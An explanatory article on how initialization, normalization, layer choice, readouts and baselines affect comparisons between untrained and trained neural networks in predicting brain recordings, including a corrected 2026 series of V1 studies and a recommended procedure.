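How random weights are drawn can determine whether an untrained network appears to have an ability at all. In *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language*, Hosseini, Schrimpf and colleagues (2024) compared two untrained versions of GPT-2 using fMRI recordings of people reading 627 sentences. They fitted regressions to predict each voxel's response in the brain's language areas from the model's activity at the last word of each sentence.

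With the standard initialization from the Hugging Face software library, untrained GPT-2 predicted the recordings well above chance, though significantly worse than the trained model. When the researchers instead drew all the weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02, the untrained model's predictions were no better than chance. The untrained share is therefore either clearly positive or about zero depending on the initialization, even with the same architecture, recordings and trained model.

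Layer normalization is the likely cause. It multiplies each rescaled value by a weight that normally starts at 1. Drawing these weights from a distribution centred on zero instead shrinks the input to attention and the MLPs to about a fiftieth of its usual size, so each word's vector probably contains little information from the words before it. This explanation fits earlier researchers' suggestion that untrained models predict brain activity because they blend neighbouring words. Hosseini and colleagues confirmed that activity still passed through the layers and that changing the standard deviation made little difference.

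Hosseini and colleagues introduced the second version to separate the architecture from any bias that developers had built into the standard initialization. But drawing every weight around zero is also an initialization, and no network can run without one. The initialization that training started from is the better control for measuring what training added. Both versions predicted reading times above chance, so the researchers moved those results to the supplement, reasoning that such predictions probably don't depend on how the model represents language.

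The trained score is more stable in this case. GPT-2 models trained on 100 million words, about what a child hears in ten years, predicted the recordings as well as the fully trained model. Models trained on 1 million or 10 million words did significantly worse. Training's share should therefore hardly change beyond 100 million words.

The size of the weights can also matter. Heap and colleagues' re-randomized models kept the overall size of the trained weights in each matrix, while the step-0 model did not. On several measures, the re-randomized models were closer to the trained one. A step-0 model shows what was there before training, while a re-randomized model shows what remains of the trained model when its weights keep their overall size but lose their arrangement. Because training set that size, a re-randomized model is not strictly untrained.

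Differences in initialization can also confound comparisons between learning methods. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* compared four methods with one untrained network. Two of the methods started from weights about 2.4 times as large as the untrained network's, so those two differ from the control in initialization as well as training.

### Normalization, layers and readouts

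Even with the right weights, a researcher must decide how to run the untrained network and what to fit to its outputs. Batch normalization is easy to get wrong because a new network has only default values for the stored mean and variance. When Leutenegger set these statistics in the untrained V1 network by passing small training images through it, the network's score in representational similarity analysis shifted by 0.047 for one participant, more than its disputed average lead of 0.030 over the trained network. A fitted regression gave almost the same score with either set of statistics.

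The choice of layer had a similar effect. In the original V1 comparison, the untrained network scored 0.053 with its first convolutional layer and 0.102 with a later, fully connected layer. The trained network did best with its first layer, at 0.022. Choosing the best layer for each network would have more than doubled the untrained network's lead. Using the trained network's best layer for both can put the control at a disadvantage.

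Fitting a readout to an untrained network can raise its accuracy from chance to well above it. The untrained V1 network scored at chance on CIFAR-10 because its random output layer had not been fitted to match features to class names. The random networks of Saxe and colleagues did far better on similar images because they had a fitted classifier.

Fitting more features can widen the trained network's lead over the untrained one. In one of Leutenegger's regressions on V1 recordings from eight people, the trained network led by 0.017 when each network supplied 32 features, by 0.054 with 512, and by 0.070 with 2,048. The additional features described where in the image each filter responded, and this information apparently helped the trained filters more.

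With 512 features, the trained network scored 0.395 and the untrained one scored 0.342, which is 87 percent of the trained score when both are measured from zero. But a simple description of brightness and contrast scored 0.417. Neither network improves on that baseline, so there is no gain to split between training and the untrained network.

A useless model may score below zero. In a smaller dataset, Leutenegger shuffled the images so that the features no longer matched the recordings, and the regression scored −0.074. The score can be negative because the researcher leaves out part of the data, fits the model on the rest and repeats this for each part. If the part left out has unusually high responses, the rest has a lower average, so a model that just predicts that average will predict too low. On this dataset the trained network scored 0.086 and the untrained one about 0.043. The untrained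 network therefore achieves 50 percent of the trained network's score when both are measured from zero, but 73 percent when both are measured from the shuffled score.

### A claim about training and V1, and its correction

A series of papers from 2026 shows how several of these choices can combine. In May, *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (Leutenegger, 2026) reported that training makes image networks less similar to V1. After one pass through the training images, a network trained by backpropagation, the usual way of computing gradients, had lost 90 percent of its similarity to V1. Networks trained by predictive coding and spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), two methods that adjust each weight using only nearby activity, had lost 25 and 31 percent. Leutenegger concluded that backpropagation is especially destructive and that local learning preserves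 brain-like structure.

In August, Leutenegger withdrew that conclusion because of a software error. Batch normalization rescales each batch of images by the batch's own mean and variance during training, but it should use stored values during testing. In the networks trained with the two local methods, the software had stayed in training mode, so it kept removing the drift in activity that the study counted as damage.

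With the error fixed, predictive coding reduced similarity to V1 by 0.040, backpropagation by 0.031, and STDP by 0.018. The predictive-coding network's first-layer filters had changed by only about 2 percent, so the stored normalization values probably caused much of its decline, although Leutenegger did not test this directly.

The correction still found that every learning method reduced similarity to V1. But the brain comparison used images 224 pixels wide, seven times the width of the training images. In *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex*, Leutenegger (2026) tested the same networks at six image sizes. At the training size of 32 pixels, the untrained network's score was 98 percent of the trained network's, measured from zero. At 224 pixels, the untrained network scored 0.053 and the trained network 0.023, which raises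 the untrained share to 230 percent with no change in either network's weights.

Two larger networks trained on images 224 pixels wide also matched V1 best at small sizes, which is evidence against the explanation that a trained network works best at the size it was trained on. The untrained network's lead did not come from extra detail in the larger images either. It was 0.030 with the original images and 0.035 after Leutenegger removed the detail by shrinking them to 32 pixels and enlarging them again. The average brightness of each image, a single number, matched V1 as well as the untrained network did.

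By November, the remaining claim had also failed. When Leutenegger removed the response pattern common to all images from the brain data, the untrained network's lead fell from 0.030 to 0.005. In a separate analysis, giving every channel of the networks the same mean and spread put the trained network ahead by 0.011 at 224 pixels and 0.012 at 32 pixels, so the effect of image size also disappeared.

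Leutenegger also ran 28 different versions of the similarity analysis on the original recordings. The untrained network was clearly ahead in 5, the trained network in 9, and the other 14 were inconclusive. A researcher who ran only one version could have found either network ahead, depending on which version they chose.

The trained network's advantage in the lateral occipital complex, an area that responds to objects, held up better. It matched the recordings more closely than the untrained network at both 32 and 224 pixels, and it stayed ahead after the channels were put on the same scale. The difference was small, at 0.007 to 0.012, and in some other versions of the analysis it was too uncertain to count as a lead.

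### A case with a large gap

The untrained control in *Reason to Play* leaves little doubt that training mattered for the language models. Momchil Tomov and colleagues had released fMRI recordings of 21 people learning unfamiliar video games. The researchers gave Qwen 3.5 models a text description of the screen at each moment, with objects identified only by colour and position, and used the models' internal activity to predict the recordings. The regression also included button presses, the game and level, and the time elapsed, so that the models would not get credit for what this simple information could predict.

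The trained models' correlations with the recordings were 6.4 to 6.9 times those of copies with random weights. The untrained copies therefore reached about 15 percent of the trained models' correlation and explained about 2 percent as much variance. Shuffling the order of the models' activity also made the predictions much worse, so the predictions depended on what was happening in the game at the time.

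The correlations were low in absolute terms. The strongest models reached about 0.07 to 0.10 in visual areas, which corresponds to at most 1 percent of the variance. Every player produced a different game, so the researchers could not easily estimate how well a perfect model would do. They also tested the random copies at the layer that worked best in the trained model. Using the random copies' own best layer might have narrowed the gap somewhat.

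The form of the input may partly explain the difference from the V1 studies. Random filters receive the image itself, and their responses vary with its contrast, as V1's do. A random transformer that reads "green, row 3, column 5" receives nothing that resembles the picture on the screen. To use the description, a model has to represent what the words and positions mean together, which language models learn to do from text.

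### A procedure for a sound comparison

The following steps draw partly on Leutenegger's recommendations for comparing networks with brains, but most of them apply to any untrained control.

1. Choose the control to suit the question. Use the actual starting weights to measure what training added. Use new weights of the same size as the trained ones to test whether their arrangement matters. If the question is about the middle layers of a language model, add a control that keeps the trained embeddings.
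2. Draw several sets of random weights and report how much the scores vary between them.
3. Give both networks the same inputs. Check that normalization layers are in the right mode, state where their statistics came from, and test more than one image size if the size differs from the one used in training.
4. Fit a separate readout to each network, with the same number of features and the same search over settings. Choose each network's layer on data that you don't use for the final score.
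5. Run a simple method without a network, and repeat the whole analysis with shuffled data to find the true chance level. Where possible, estimate the highest score that the noise in the data allows.
6. Report U, T and B with their uncertainties. Calculate a share only if T is clearly above B, and name the baseline each time.
7. Decide on the main analysis before seeing the results. Then try other reasonable versions of it, and repeat the comparison on a second dataset.
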